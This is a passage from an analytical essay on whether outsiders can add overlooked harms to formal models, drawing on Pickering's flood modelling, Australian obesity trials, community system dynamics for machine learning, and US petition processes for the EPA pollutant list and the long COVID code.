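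In 2003, consultants had already modelled two reservoirs in the upper catchment and concluded that only flood walls would protect Pickering well enough. But the Ryedale Flood Research Group reports that previous studies could represent only large structures, and had placed them on a tributary that contributed little to the town's floods. A resident pointed out which stream the water came from. Others knew where a few days of flooding would do little harm to farms, and where the railway made a bund impossible.

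Local knowledge also helped resolve a later problem with the model. When the scientists went back to the consultants' reports, they found figures that seemed to contradict their assumptions about the size of the 2007 flood. They took the problem to the group in May 2008, and residents explained that a farmer had altered the stretch of river from which the estimates came, which an engineer could not have known from the gauge readings alone.

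The other idea, clearing the rivers, came closer to identifying a harm that experts had left out. One resident filmed overgrown channels and another photographed them systematically, and the group matched the photographs to standard values for the roughness of a river bed. They entered these values in HEC-RAS, a widely used model developed by the US Army Corps of Engineers. The results suggested that vegetation and sediment could add quite significantly to local flooding. Government policy at the time was to reduce maintenance of rural rivers, which may protect the many people downstream but raises the risk for the few who live upstream. The group recommended that officials treat the withdrawal of maintenance as an active intervention and assess it like any other flood scheme.

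That recommendation challenges the baseline, as the fishing community might at the reservoir. If "doing nothing" includes letting a channel silt up, assessors will treat the resulting floods as natural and will not count them against the policy.

In the formal framework's terms, the residents of Pickering added actions and the state variables that go with them, such as the water behind each bund. They also corrected data and questioned a baseline. They did not need to persuade anyone that flooded homes count as a harm, because the Agency already wanted fewer flooded homes. The fishing community below the reservoir would face a harder task, since the operator gains water from the practice that strands the fish. Pickering is therefore good evidence that outsiders can change a model's structure, but weaker evidence that they can add a harm that somebody would rather leave out.

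### From the model to the flood scheme

About 200 people came to see the bund model at Pickering's town hall in October 2008. Nobody had yet validated it by conventional scientific standards, but the Environment Agency took the idea seriously. Stuart Lane and Nick Odoni, the scientists responsible for the modelling, say in *An introduction to the project* that the group's work was enough to define a new strategy, which the Agency adopted and the government funded as a demonstration project.

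For that project, which began in April 2009, modellers applied another simplified model, OVERFLOW, to the floods of November 2000 and June 2007. Forest Research (2011) reports that the modelling identified effective combinations of measures, as well as measures whose location could worsen flooding downstream. Members of the residents' group had raised a related worry at their third meeting, when they asked how delaying one stream would affect the timing of flood peaks on others.

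Building took much longer than modelling. Ryedale District Council agreed to spend £800,000 on two embankments, according to the research project's news page, *News & Events*. Forest Research (2015) reports that the partners later revised the design, raised more money from other public bodies, presented the new version to residents in January 2013 and applied for planning permission the next month. The main bund was due for completion in summer 2015, about eight years after the flood of June 2007, and the residents' group accounted for little more than one of those years.

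Changing a software limit on gate speed requires no earthworks, so a verified controller could be revised sooner. But re-verification involves steps similar to finding money, redesigning and getting approval, so anyone who allows time only for the workshops will underestimate the delay.

What the partners built also differed from what the group had modelled. Nisbet, Roe and colleagues (2015), in *Slowing the Flow at Pickering*, list one large bund that can store 120,000 cubic metres of water, 129 woody debris dams in the Pickering Beck catchment and 38 in the neighbouring River Seven catchment, and 187 small heather-bale dams. The partners planted 29 hectares of riverside woodland, against targets of 50 hectares of riverside and 30 of floodplain woodland. The other measures in the Pickering Beck catchment added less than a tenth as much storage as the large bund, though Nisbet and colleagues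 expected them to help by delaying the water as well. None of the listed measures restored the river maintenance that the group had called for.

Modelling predicted that the scheme would reduce the chance of a flood in Pickering from 25 per cent in any year to 4 per cent or less. If floods in different years are independent, this cuts the chance of at least one flood in ten years from about 94 per cent to about 34 per cent. Residents should still expect to see a flood at some point.

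Testing that prediction is slow, because one dry winter provides little evidence. The beck nearly flooded the town in November 2012, when some of the measures were in place but not the large bund. Residents believed the measures had prevented a flood, but Nisbet and colleagues found the data inconclusive. The full scheme faced a real test on Boxing Day 2015. *Slowing the Flow at Pickering*, Forest Research's web page on the project, estimates that the scheme reduced the flood peak by around 15 to 20 per cent, with half of the reduction due to the main storage area and half to the measures upstream. It concludes with fairly high certainty that this kept water out of a few homes and the town's museum.

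The government's announcement, *Slowing the Flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding*, shows that the partnership that built the scheme carried out that analysis. Sceptics pointed out that less rain had fallen on Pickering than elsewhere. The Environment Agency also warned that the scheme would not work in extreme rainfall, according to BBC News' *Pickering leaky dams flood prevention scheme 'a success'*. The scheme has this limit because the bund can fill up. If it had to hold back 5 cubic metres a second, it would be full in 6 hours and 40 minutes, and after that it would pass on any water that arrived.

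It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the residents. In 2007 the Environment Agency's own plan for the catchment had already recommended looking for places to store water. A national review of that summer's floods, led by Sir Michael Pitt, then called for more use of natural processes, and Nisbet and colleagues present the Pickering project as a response to it. The group probably helped to adapt a general policy to the place and make it acceptable to the town, but there is no matching town without a residents' group to compare Pickering with.

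The group's claim that its work was cheap should also be treated with caution. It compared the cost of its research, under £110,000, with the more than £750,000 that the local press said others had spent exploring options for the town. But the two sums paid for different work. The group's research produced a promising idea, which engineers still had to turn into a safe design.

### How common such changes are

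Pickering is unusual even among projects that involve the public. According to *A transdisciplinary account of water research*, "participatory modelling" has become an umbrella term for almost any contact between modellers and stakeholders. Far fewer accounts describe a process that began with a blank page and little idea of what the group would model, so most published projects gave participants less chance to change the model's structure than the label implies. The paper includes the Portuguese project among the blank-page examples, but even there the researchers did the quantifying alone.

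Voinov, Jenni and colleagues conclude in *Tools and methods in participatory modeling* that modellers' experience and skills seem to have dominated the choice of method in most cases, and that published studies give little justification for the choice. None of the 180 papers they reviewed reported switching methods partway through. They suggest that researchers may be reluctant to report failures, and that switching takes time and money. The scientists at Pickering came close to such a switch when they replaced CRUM2D, but its replacement was also a simulation of flowing water.

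Voinov and colleagues found no real evidence that choosing modelling methods by habit is wrong, but they expect more careful selection to give better results. The choice can determine whether a model reveals a harm. A modeller trained in system dynamics, which tracks total quantities as they rise and fall, may represent the valley's fish as one stock. That total can recover while the lower channels stay empty, so the model would include the fish without showing who had lost them. An agent-based model, which simulates individual people or households, could represent the families on the lower channels separately and show their loss.

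*Stakeholder participation for environmental management* (2008), a literature review, found that researchers had tested few of the claims made for participation. It did find evidence that participation can improve environmental decisions by bringing in more complete information, but the quality of the decisions depended strongly on the quality of the process. The review also describes growing disillusionment among participants who had not seen the promised benefits.

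Later work has not removed the difficulty. *No Stakeholder Is an Island*, a paper on the human side of participatory modelling, calls for experiments on what helps participants learn, but acknowledges that the effect of any one factor is hard to isolate in such small groups. Researchers also tend to write up their own projects, as the team at Pickering did. These studies can show that outsiders sometimes change a model in useful ways, but they give no sound basis for estimating how often that happens or how often it leads to a different decision. They support the reply's first condition, that somebody notices the missing harm, more than its later ones.

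*In search of 'lost' knowledge and outsourced expertise in flood risk management* used interviews with consultants, drainage engineers and others to study the aftermath of the 2007 floods in East Yorkshire. It cautions against treating local knowledge as good and expert knowledge as suspect, and argues that the two are always mixed. This fits Pickering, where residents knew which stream mattered but needed a program to find out how much water a bund would hold.

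Repeating Pickering for every verified system would be difficult. Landström and colleagues say that competency groups depend on an existing controversy, have unpredictable outcomes and cannot become a standard method for solving a type of problem. The maintainer of a list of harms needs a method that can be used routinely. Landström, Becker and colleagues (2019) later developed a lighter technique called community modelling, which uses few resources and standardised software, recruits participants strategically and deliberately connects them with decision-makers. This should be easier to repeat, but with standard software participants would again have to work within a structure that somebody else wrote. At Pickering, HEC-RAS could represent overgrown rivers, but CRUM2D could not represent bunds. A petitioner could likewise add a harm only if the standard tool could represent it.

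*Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence* proposes using competency groups to inform assessments of AI risk. For the reservoir controller, such a group could use a rough simulation to discover that the speed of the gates matters, much as the group at Pickering used its laptops. But a rough simulation can't support a guarantee. Formal modellers would have to rebuild it with defensible bounds on its errors, and they might leave the fish out again when they simplify it. The participants should therefore check that the rebuilt model still includes the harm they described.

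### Power among the participants

Critics of participation object that the view of participants with more knowledge, time or confidence can pass for everyone's in the finished model. This objection is serious for a list of harms, because an operator could answer a later complaint by pointing out that the community helped write the list, even if the people complaining took no part or never felt able to speak.

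Practitioners largely accept that participatory modelling can exclude people and their views. Voinov and colleagues write that the choice of method can empower some participants at the expense of others, who may already be disadvantaged. Project leaders who know a method well can steer a group that is new to it. In the worst cases, the method forcibly replaces the participants' way of understanding the world with the modeller's. Limited time and money also mean that every project leaves out some people who would have liked to take part.

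Voinov and colleagues recommend telling participants both what is decided and how, and involving them in choosing the method. In some projects, stakeholders could design the study before the research team forms. The model can also help, because people may find it easier to discuss a painful or taboo subject by pointing at a diagram than by accusing a neighbour. *No Stakeholder Is an Island* lists questions facilitators should ask themselves, such as whether they favour a method only because they know it, and who benefits from the current system. Bots and van Daalen mention one project in rural communities that avoided modelling so that outsiders would not impose their way of thinking.

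The organisers at Pickering did some of this. Sue Bradley, who coordinated the group, visited each resident between meetings to hear opinions they might not voice in front of the others. She posted printed copies of the online discussion to members who could not or did not use the website. Residents had at first hesitated to offer what they knew, and the Ryedale Flood Research Group says the maps, the objects they brought and the hands-on modelling gave them confidence. It also reported that a majority supported upstream storage, but that doubts remained about whether it was feasible. The maintainer of a list of harms could easily do the same by publishing dissent next to each entry, which would make it harder for an operator to claim that everyone had agreed.

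These answers mostly concern people who already take part. The Pickering group recruited volunteers as individuals and did not try to represent landowners or any other interest. When members discussed where to store water, one predicted that moorland farmers would accept a paid scheme straight away because they earned so little. The later project fell short of its woodland targets, and Nisbet and colleagues attribute this to landowners' finances in the River Seven catchment. Storing floodwater for a few days is a different request from planting trees, so the prediction may still have been right about water storage. Even so, the planners had underestimated what the landowners could lose, and the landowners could refuse because they owned the land. A family that fishes below a dam cannot refuse in this way, and if nobody invites it to the workshop, it will need another way to get its losses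 listed.

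## What does participatory modelling in public health show?

Public-health researchers have tested participatory modelling with comparison groups, which Pickering lacked. In two trials in Victoria, Australia, they randomly chose which communities would go first in building a model of childhood obesity and acting on it. They then weighed and measured schoolchildren in those communities and in the ones that had to wait.

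Neither trial found a clear effect on the children's weight. Both reported better quality of life, though in one of them much of the difference existed before the programme began. The trials are also limited as evidence about verified AI, because the communities drew diagrams of causes but did not have to turn them into equations, which is the step where a formal specification is most likely to leave out a harm.

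### How a group gets from arrows to equations

Both trials used group model building, in which a facilitator helps a group draw and sometimes simulate a model of a problem its members share. The method comes from system dynamics. A version called community-based system dynamics also aims to enable the community to build models afterwards without the experts. That would matter for an open list of harms, because people may discover a harm years after the workshops end.

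Facilitators usually work from scripts, written plans for exercises such as naming the causes of a problem or linking them with arrows. In Victoria they also used STICKE, software that supports this kind of drawing and discussion, according to Deakin University's *Research Impact* (2024).

The first product is normally a causal loop diagram. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities it connects move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) uses lending as an example. When a group's average credit score rises, its members receive more loans, and the additional borrowers make more payments, which raise the score. Every arrow in this loop is positive, so the loop amplifies any rise or fall in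 the score. But more borrowers also means more defaults, which lower the score. That second loop has one negative arrow, so it counteracts any change in the score.

The diagram can't show which loop is stronger. Suppose 100 more people borrow, each one who repays adds 10 points to the group's total score, and each one who defaults removes 100. The total rises by 120 points if 8 people default, but falls by 100 if 10 do. Both outcomes fit the same arrows, so a verifier would also need the numbers.

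A stock and flow diagram is the bridge to those numbers, because whoever draws it has to define each quantity and how it accumulates. Let *B*ₜ be the number of borrowers in year *t*. Then

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *B*ₜ + *L*ₜ − *P*ₜ − *D*ₜ,

where *L*ₜ is the number of people who take out loans that year, *P*ₜ the number who pay them off and *D*ₜ the number who default. Modellers draw a small cloud wherever a flow enters or leaves the model. People who flow into a cloud have no further effect on anything in it.

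Suppose 1,000 people have loans, and each year 200 people borrow, 150 pay off their debts and 50 default. The number of borrowers stays at 1,000, so the lending system looks stable. After ten years there have been 500 defaults, but the model contains nothing about what happened to those people afterwards. Someone who defaulted could point to the cloud and ask what happens to the people in it. The modellers could then replace the cloud with a second stock, people shut out of credit, which grows by *D*ₜ each year and shrinks as people regain access.

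The diagram makes some omissions easier to spot than equations would. In the reservoir model, water leaving through the gates would run into a cloud, and a member of the fishing community might well ask what lies there. But a cloud only marks a flow that somebody chose to stop following. If the dam changed the river's temperature and the diagram didn't include heat at all, no cloud would mark the omission.

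### What the obesity trials found

The first trial, the Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies for Childhood Obesity (WHO STOPS), covered ten communities in south-west Victoria. Five started in 2015. The others were to follow in 2017, but bushfires, staff turnover and changing priorities delayed them until 2019, which gave the researchers a four-year comparison. Le, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Cost‐Effectiveness of a Cluster Randomised Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies*. In each community, leaders attended three workshops and built a causal loop diagram of what caused obesity locally. A local health organisation then helped people plan and carry out measures they chose themselves.

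The researchers compared children by BMI z-score, which measures how far a child's body mass index is from the average for their age and sex. In the communities that had started, the average score fell between 2015 and 2017 but rose between 2017 and 2019, according to *Four-Year Behavioral, Health-Related Quality of Life, and BMI Outcomes* (2021). Children there ate less takeaway food, although boys ate more unhealthy snacks. The research team had reduced its support in the third and fourth years and suspected that this was one reason for the reversal.

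That suspicion shaped the second trial, RESPOND, in ten local government areas in north-east Victoria. The researchers trained local health, education and council staff to run the workshops in their place, through a two-day course and ten shorter sessions. This directly tested the claim that a community can learn to model without outside experts, but the pandemic spoiled the test. *Three-year behavioural, health-related quality of life, and body mass index outcomes* (Allender, Gaskin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the areas spent 134 days in lockdown. The first five carried out only part of their plans, and the other five never started and became the control group.

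The results below show how much more or less each measure changed in the communities that built models than in those that did not. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Trial and follow-up | BMI z-score (lower is better) | Quality of life, out of 100 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| WHO STOPS, two years | −0.09 (−0.24 to 0.06) | 2.3 (0.0 to 4.6) |
| WHO STOPS, four years | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 3.0 (0.6 to 5.3) |
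| RESPOND, three years | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.11) | 3.9 (1.0 to 6.9) |

All three ranges for BMI include zero, so the figures do not support Allender and colleagues' conclusion that RESPOND "had positive effects on BMIz". The figures don't rule out a useful effect either. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.13, but the share of schools taking part fell from 60 per cent in 2019 to 30 per cent in 2022, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 0.10.

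Most of RESPOND's 3.9-point effect on quality of life comes from a gap between the groups at the start. Children in the control areas fell from 77.3 points to 71.1, while children in the modelling areas fell from 74.5 to 72.3, so the groups ended only 1.2 points apart. The whole effect was among boys, whose average fell from 79.1 to 72.7 in the control areas and rose slightly from 72.5 to 73.4 in the modelling areas. Allender and colleagues suggest that the programme protected children from the effects of lockdown, and it may have, but the control boys' unusually high scores in 2019 might also have fallen back towards the average without any lockdown.

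The children filled in the questionnaires themselves, and *Protocol for the measurement of changes in knowledge and engagement* explains that the researchers could not hide which areas were in the programme, because whole communities took part. Trained staff measured height and weight, so expectations are less likely to have affected those figures than the questionnaire answers.

Larger samples do show an effect on weight, but a very small one. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which Jacobs and colleagues pooled seven community programmes, including WHO STOPS. BMI z-scores rose in all the children, but by 0.036 less in the communities with programmes, and children from poorer backgrounds benefited more. Such an analysis still can't separate the effect of the modelling from that of the rest of the programme, because the control communities in WHO STOPS and RESPOND lacked the extra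 staff and the planned measures as well as the workshops. To find out what the diagrams contributed, researchers would have to give a third group of communities the same money and staff and let them plan in the ordinary way.

Over two years, WHO STOPS cost an average of 382,905 Australian dollars per community, including 75,728 for workshops and 268,277 for the local organisation that kept the work going. The organisation's stability seems to have mattered too. Le and colleagues compared two communities and found that the one that kept its staff carried out 86 actions to prevent childhood obesity in two years, while the other, which went through several staff changes and a series of natural disasters, carried out 9. If the maintainer of a list of harms budgeted only for workshops, it would probably get a good first list but few revisions.

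Neither trial did much to test whether people officials overlook would draw a different diagram. In RESPOND, partner agencies recruited 10 to 20 community leaders for the workshops in each area, though the third workshop was an open forum. In two of the WHO STOPS communities, steering committees built the diagrams, according to *Collaboration in Complex Systems*. These people knew their towns well, but they are more like the dam's operator and the local council than the families who fish below the dam.

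### What participants learn

Evidence that modelling changes the people who take part is more plentiful, but much of it is hard to compare. In *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom collected 107 cases and found that project teams had assessed and reported them in very different ways. Dwyer and Stave (2008), in *Group Model Building Wins*, note that 88 per cent of those cases had positive results, but that most were studies of a single project. Without a comparison group, a single project can't show whether an ordinary meeting would have worked as well.

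By 2016 there were at least 45 quantitative studies of group model building. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016, *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*) found some evidence that it supports communication and agreement better than traditional facilitation. They found no comparison with other methods of structuring a problem, and little evidence on which modelling tools suit which situations. They also called for more objective measures to supplement participant surveys.

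Participants may retain what they learn. *Evaluating immediate and long-term impacts of qualitative group model building workshops* (Scott, Cavana and Cameron, 2013) assessed four groups in New Zealand before a three-hour workshop, immediately after it and 12 months later. According to follow-up interviews reported in *Mechanisms for understanding mental model change*, participants still had the insights a year later.

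In one of the more useful comparisons, Dwyer and Stave studied two groups in Las Vegas that spent more than a year on recommendations for managing the city's growth. One had professional facilitators, and the other built a system dynamics model. Dwyer and Stave sorted more than 2,700 comments from the meetings by subject. The facilitated group went almost straight to solutions and spent less than 5 per cent of its discussion on what caused the problem. The modelling group discussed the problem, then its causes, then the options. This is encouraging for listing harms, since a group that never discusses causes is unlikely to connect empty nets with the gates upstream. But Dwyer and Stave ran the modelling group themselves and scored both groups. The members also differed, with citizens who represented rival interests in the facilitated group and local government staff in the modelling group.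 The staff may have found it easier to work patiently through causes.

Saving money on the process seems risky. Gerrits (2017) tested shortcuts in an experiment, found that they negatively affected most of the variables measured, and recommended against them. The maintainer of a list of harms, with dozens of petitions to handle, would be under constant pressure to take such shortcuts.

*On Evaluating the Performance of Problem Structuring Methods* (Rouwette, Vennix and Felling, 2009) describes a dispute over whether experiments can settle any of this. Eden, who developed a related method, argues that a controlled experiment removes the features that make a real problem difficult, so its results mislead. Finlay replies that even complex situations must have regularities, which field experiments and questionnaires can detect. Finlay has the better case here, because a maintainer would have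 to follow the same procedure many times, for different harms and with different staff, and relying on a procedure whose effects nobody could study would be reckless.

Critics also say these methods succeed only when their proponents run them. The Australian evidence is not yet enough to settle this. Peter Hovmand, who wrote a book on community-based system dynamics, helped design WHO STOPS, and the pandemic interrupted RESPOND before its locally trained staff could show what they could do alone.

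Many of these studies measure success by whether participants communicated well and reached agreement, but the reply to the exclusion critique depends on whether revision adds harms that were left out. A group can agree on a diagram that leaves out the fish, and a lone participant who insists on adding them might lower the consensus score.

### A proposal for machine learning

In 2020, Martin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed using community-based system dynamics when developers decide what a machine-learning system should predict. Their main example is an algorithm that American health-care providers used to choose patients with complex health needs for special programmes. The developers had data on spending, so they predicted each patient's costs and treated high costs as a sign of high need. But African Americans had spent less because they had worse access to care.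 The algorithm therefore tended to underestimate their risk and deny them help, as Obermeyer and colleagues discovered in 2019.

Martin and colleagues trace the error to the causal belief that sicker people always spend more on care. Product managers, executives and analysts form such beliefs from their own lives and seldom write them down. In a diagram, they would have had to draw the arrow from need to spending. Martin and colleagues think a workshop that included African American community members with experience of the health system would probably have prevented the mistake. That is plausible, but nobody held such a workshop, so the example shows only what participation might have caught.

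Their second argument is that most machine-learning tools work on a snapshot of data, while lending and health care involve feedback and delays over time. A patient who is refused help this year may avoid doctors next year, spend even less and get a still lower score. System dynamics can represent that loop, which a snapshot does not show.

In a companion paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) extend the proposal to every stage of product development. They argue that no individual can perceive the whole of the society in which a product will operate, so everyone's theory of what causes a problem is incomplete, and developers should combine their theories with those of the people affected. This is a practical response to the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues described. However, combining partial views does not guarantee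 a complete one, since everyone in a group can miss the same thing. The companies that fund and own a product also decide what to do with the diagram.

Martin and colleagues cite the method's record in ecology, public health and social work, but they do not report a machine-learning project that used it. In those other fields, there is better evidence about what participants learn than about what happens afterwards.

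### What gets lost on the way to the equations

The trials measured the children, and most of the other studies assessed the participants. To test the reply to the exclusion critique, researchers would also have to examine the models by comparing each diagram with the list of causes that officials started from, counting the additions, and checking how many appeared in the equations. The workshops in WHO STOPS and RESPOND ended with diagrams and plans for action, so no cause had to be put into an equation. This may not matter for preventing obesity, since a town can open a food market without an equation for it. The scientists at Pickering did include the residents' bunds in the equations, but they had a program that could represent bunds and the data to run it.

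The health-care algorithm shows how a cause could disappear. Let *n* be a patient's need for care, let *a* be a number between 0 and 1 that expresses access to it, and suppose that spending is

*c* = *a* × *n*.

One patient has a need of 12 and access of 0.5, and another has a need of 6 and full access. Both have spent 6, so an algorithm that ranks patients by spending gives them the same rank, although the first is twice as sick. A third patient, with a need of 7 and full access, has spent 7 and ranks above both.

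A workshop participant could add access to the diagram in a minute by drawing an arrow from it to spending. The modeller then has to find a value of *a* for each patient. Billing records contain only *c*, and many combinations of *a* and *n* produce the same *c*, so the modeller can't work out access from spending. Somebody would have to collect new data, perhaps on insurance, distance to a clinic or missed appointments, or measure need directly from medical tests. If nobody pays for that, the modeller may drop *a* from the equation, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone, as the developers originally assumed. The new model would then have the same bias as the old one, even though a workshop participant had added access to the diagram.

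This loss probably affects outsiders' contributions most. Institutions keep data on the quantities they already manage, such as bills, hospital visits and gate positions, so data tend to exist for the causes that experts propose. There are often no data on causes that people know from experience, because no institution had a reason to collect any. Quantification can then unintentionally filter out the additions that participation was meant to bring in.

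Formal verification offers a partial remedy that an ordinary prediction does not, because a proof can cover a range of values for access. Suppose the modellers know only that *a* lies between 0.5 and 1, and the specification forbids excluding any patient with a need above 10 from the programme. A patient who has spent more than 5 might have a need above 10, so the verifier will approve only a system that admits everyone who has spent more than 5. That includes the patient with a need of 12. If the modellers had set *a* to 1, the cut-off would have been 10, and the system could have excluded that patient.

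Because the rule is cautious, it also admits the patient with a need of 6, and the programme may not have enough places. But the operator now has a reason to pay for better data on access, since a narrower range would let it admit fewer people who don't need help. It would not have that reason if the modellers dropped the variable.

Participants therefore need to know which variables the modellers have dropped. With each version of the list, the maintainer could publish every arrow in the community's diagram that has no counterpart in the equations, and explain why it was left out. This would take the modellers little extra time if they kept notes as they worked, and the next petitioner would know where to start.

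## What happens when a list of harms is open to petition?

In the United States, anyone may petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to add a substance to the Clean Air Act's list of hazardous air pollutants. Since Congress wrote the list in 1990, the EPA has added one substance, a cleaning solvent, and that took more than eleven years from the first petition. Open channels can be faster. Patients named long COVID in May 2020, and American doctors had a diagnostic code for it by October 2021. Additions can also be reversed. The EPA formally recognised greenhouse gases as a danger in 2009, ten years after a petition, and withdrew that finding in February 2026.

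None of these lists governs a verified AI system. But in each case outsiders pressed an official body to recognise a harm, and the body had to decide whether to do so. The modelling workshops in Pickering and Victoria did not test this.

### Eleven years to list a solvent

On paper, the Clean Air Act's petition process has much of what the reply to the exclusion critique requires. A petitioner must show that a substance "may reasonably be anticipated to cause" harm to health or the environment. The EPA must grant or deny the petition within 18 months and publish its reasons, and it may not refuse merely because it lacks staff or time. These rules and most of the dates below come from the 2022 Federal Register notice that finally listed the solvent.

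The solvent is 1-bromopropane, or 1-BP, which businesses use in adhesives, in dry cleaning, and to clean metal and electronics. In October 2010, a trade association, the Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance, petitioned to have it listed. New York State's environmental department did the same in 2011.

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the petitions were complete | October 2010 | February 2015 | 4 years 3 months |
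| Drafting a decision | February 2015 | January 2017 | 1 year 11 months |
| Taking comments and deciding | January 2017 | June 2020 | 3 years 5 months |
| Putting the solvent on the list | June 2020 | February 2022 | 1 year 8 months |

The longest stage came before the EPA had begun to weigh the evidence. In April 2012 the agency told the alliance that its petition was incomplete, and in November the alliance sent risk assessments for several types of facility. In *Notice of Intent to File Citizen Suit*, the alliance's lawyer, Norman (2014), argued that the 18 months had started that November and had run out in May 2014. The EPA had replied in March 2014 that it had not yet decided whether the petition was complete. Under the statute, the 18 months run from "receipt of a petition", but the EPA counts them from receipt of a complete one and decides for itself when a petition is complete. Norman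 gave the required 60 days' notice of a lawsuit in December 2014, and the EPA declared the petitions complete on the 49th day.

That gave the EPA until August 2016, even on its own reading. It published a draft decision in favour of listing in January 2017, eleven days before a new president took office. Albemarle, a manufacturer of 1-BP, then called the petitioners' emission estimates inadequate and asked for more time so that commenters could use figures factories had just begun to report. The agency extended the comment deadline to October 2017, but Albemarle sent nothing further, according to EPA's *Granting Petitions To Add 1-bromopropane (Also Known as 1-BP) to the List* (2020). The agency received only 12 comments, 10 of them in favour.

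The EPA still did not decide until June 2020. In August 2019, the acting head of its air office had promised a decision "shortly." A spokeswoman told E&E News that the office had been completing its analysis while finishing work that had court-ordered and statutory deadlines. The petitions also had a statutory deadline, but nobody had obtained a court order to enforce it.

The EPA granted the petitions, but adding 1-BP to the list required a separate rule. Environmental groups sued over the missing rule in August 2020, according to Earthjustice's *After 30 Years, EPA Finally Adds to Hazardous Air Pollutant List*. The EPA also had to work out how an addition would affect its existing regulations, which it had written for a list that had never grown. It asked the public about this in June 2021, concluded that it needed further rules, and listed the solvent before writing them.

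Even then, no emission standard limited 1-BP itself. In guidance for industry, EPA (2022) explained that a plant able to emit 10 tons of 1-BP a year would now count as a major source. It would need an operating permit and might have to meet existing standards for equipment such as boilers. The revision lag continued after February 2022, and the law sets no deadline for writing a standard after a new listing. A verified system could have the same gap if the maintainer listed a new harm but left the specification unchanged.

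### Why a trade association asked for regulation

The Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance petitioned for regulation of 1-BP, a solvent that competed with its members' products. The alliance complained that sellers were marketing 1-BP as an "unregulated alternative", E&E News reports. The federal standard for solvent cleaning covered three older chemicals, including perchloroethylene, but not 1-BP. A factory could avoid the standard by switching to 1-BP, and the makers of the older solvents would lose the sale.

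The alliance was nevertheless right about the harm. The government's National Toxicology Program had found clear evidence that 1-BP causes cancer in rats and mice. The alliance's analysis estimated the highest risk near a degreasing plant in Collegeville, Pennsylvania, where the most exposed person had a lifetime cancer risk of 38 in a million. The plant later reported emitting about 70 tons a year, which EPA took as support for the estimate. A rule against petitioners with a commercial interest would have blocked the first petition and perhaps the threat of a lawsuit that prompted EPA to act on it.

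But competitors will only sponsor petitions that would hurt a rival's business. At the reservoir, a company selling a gentler gate controller might pay for a petition about stranded fish. If every controller on the market stranded fish, no company would have a reason to pay for one.

### Removals, and the petitions still waiting

Companies can also ask the EPA to take substances off the list, and it has agreed to removals more often than to additions. Sources differ on the number of removals. The Federal Register notice lists four by the agency: caprolactam in 1996, a group of surfactants in 2000, ethylene glycol monobutyl ether in 2004 and methyl ethyl ketone in 2005. An older page, EPA's *Initial List of Hazardous Air Pollutants with Modifications*, gives only three of these and adds hydrogen sulfide, which Congress had included by mistake and removed in 1991.

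The sources also count different things. The surfactants and the glycol ether belonged to a broader entry, glycol ethers, which is still on the list. A note from South Coast AQMD, the air regulator for much of the Los Angeles area, confirms this for the glycol ether. Only caprolactam and methyl ethyl ketone had their own entries, which fits EPA (2020)'s statement that the list had shrunk from 189 entries to 187. The best count is therefore four removals by the agency, two of which deleted a whole entry, plus one by Congress. Any list of harms will cause the same confusion unless its change log distinguishes deleting an entry from narrowing one.

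Three manufacturers, AlliedSignal, BASF and DSM, petitioned for the removal of caprolactam, according to EPA (1995). The agency removed it nine months after proposing to do so, while 1-BP took five years to go from draft decision to listing. But removals can be slow too. An industry panel asked for the removal of methyl ethyl ketone in 1996 and waited nine years. The EPA refused to remove methanol.

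The next substances in line are PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals often called "forever chemicals". In August 2024, the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality (2024) announced a petition with New Mexico and New Jersey to list four of them. In March 2026, National Law Review's *PFAS Air Emissions Back on EPA's Radar* (2026) reported that 18 months had passed and that the states were pressing for an answer. The EPA may not have started counting that time, however. In December 2025, its *Amendments to the List of Hazardous Air Pollutants (HAP) of Section 112(b)* showed only one complete petition, about an unrelated chemical. So three state governments, with their own scientists and lawyers, may still be waiting for the EPA to find their petition complete, the stage that held up 1-BP for more than four years.

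### How long COVID got a code

In May 2020, Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who had fallen ill in Italy, used the hashtag #LongCovid for symptoms that did not go away. Other patients started using it, compared symptoms and pressed doctors and officials to investigate. Callard and Perego (2021) tell this history in *How and Why Patients Made Long Covid* and argue that patients made the illness visible before medicine had a name for it.

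The World Health Organization created an emergency code for a "post COVID-19 condition" in September 2020. The United States uses its own version of the international classification, so it needed a separate decision. Anyone can propose a new diagnosis to the ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee, which two federal health agencies run. The committee discusses proposals at public meetings, usually in March and September, and then takes written comments. It only advises, and the National Center for Health Statistics, one of the two agencies, decides on diagnoses. Most new codes take effect on 1 October. The American code for long COVID, U09.9, took effect on that date in 2021, about 16 months after the hashtag.

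Before long COVID had its own diagnostic code, American doctors used a general code for the after-effects of infectious diseases, so their records did not separate long COVID from the rest. The new code let researchers find and count these patients, but it did not oblige anyone to treat them or pay them a benefit.

### How greenhouse gases came off

The dispute over greenhouse gases concerned another part of the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to regulate pollutants from new vehicles once it finds that they endanger health or welfare. Nineteen organisations petitioned the EPA in October 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The agency refused in 2003, arguing that the Act didn't give it the power to do so and that regulating them would be unwise even if it did.

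The EPA had to give reasons, which the petitioners could then challenge. In 2007 the Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act, and told the agency to determine from the science whether they endanger people. The EPA concluded in December 2009 that six of them do. Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) recounts that this endangerment finding supported vehicle standards under three presidents.

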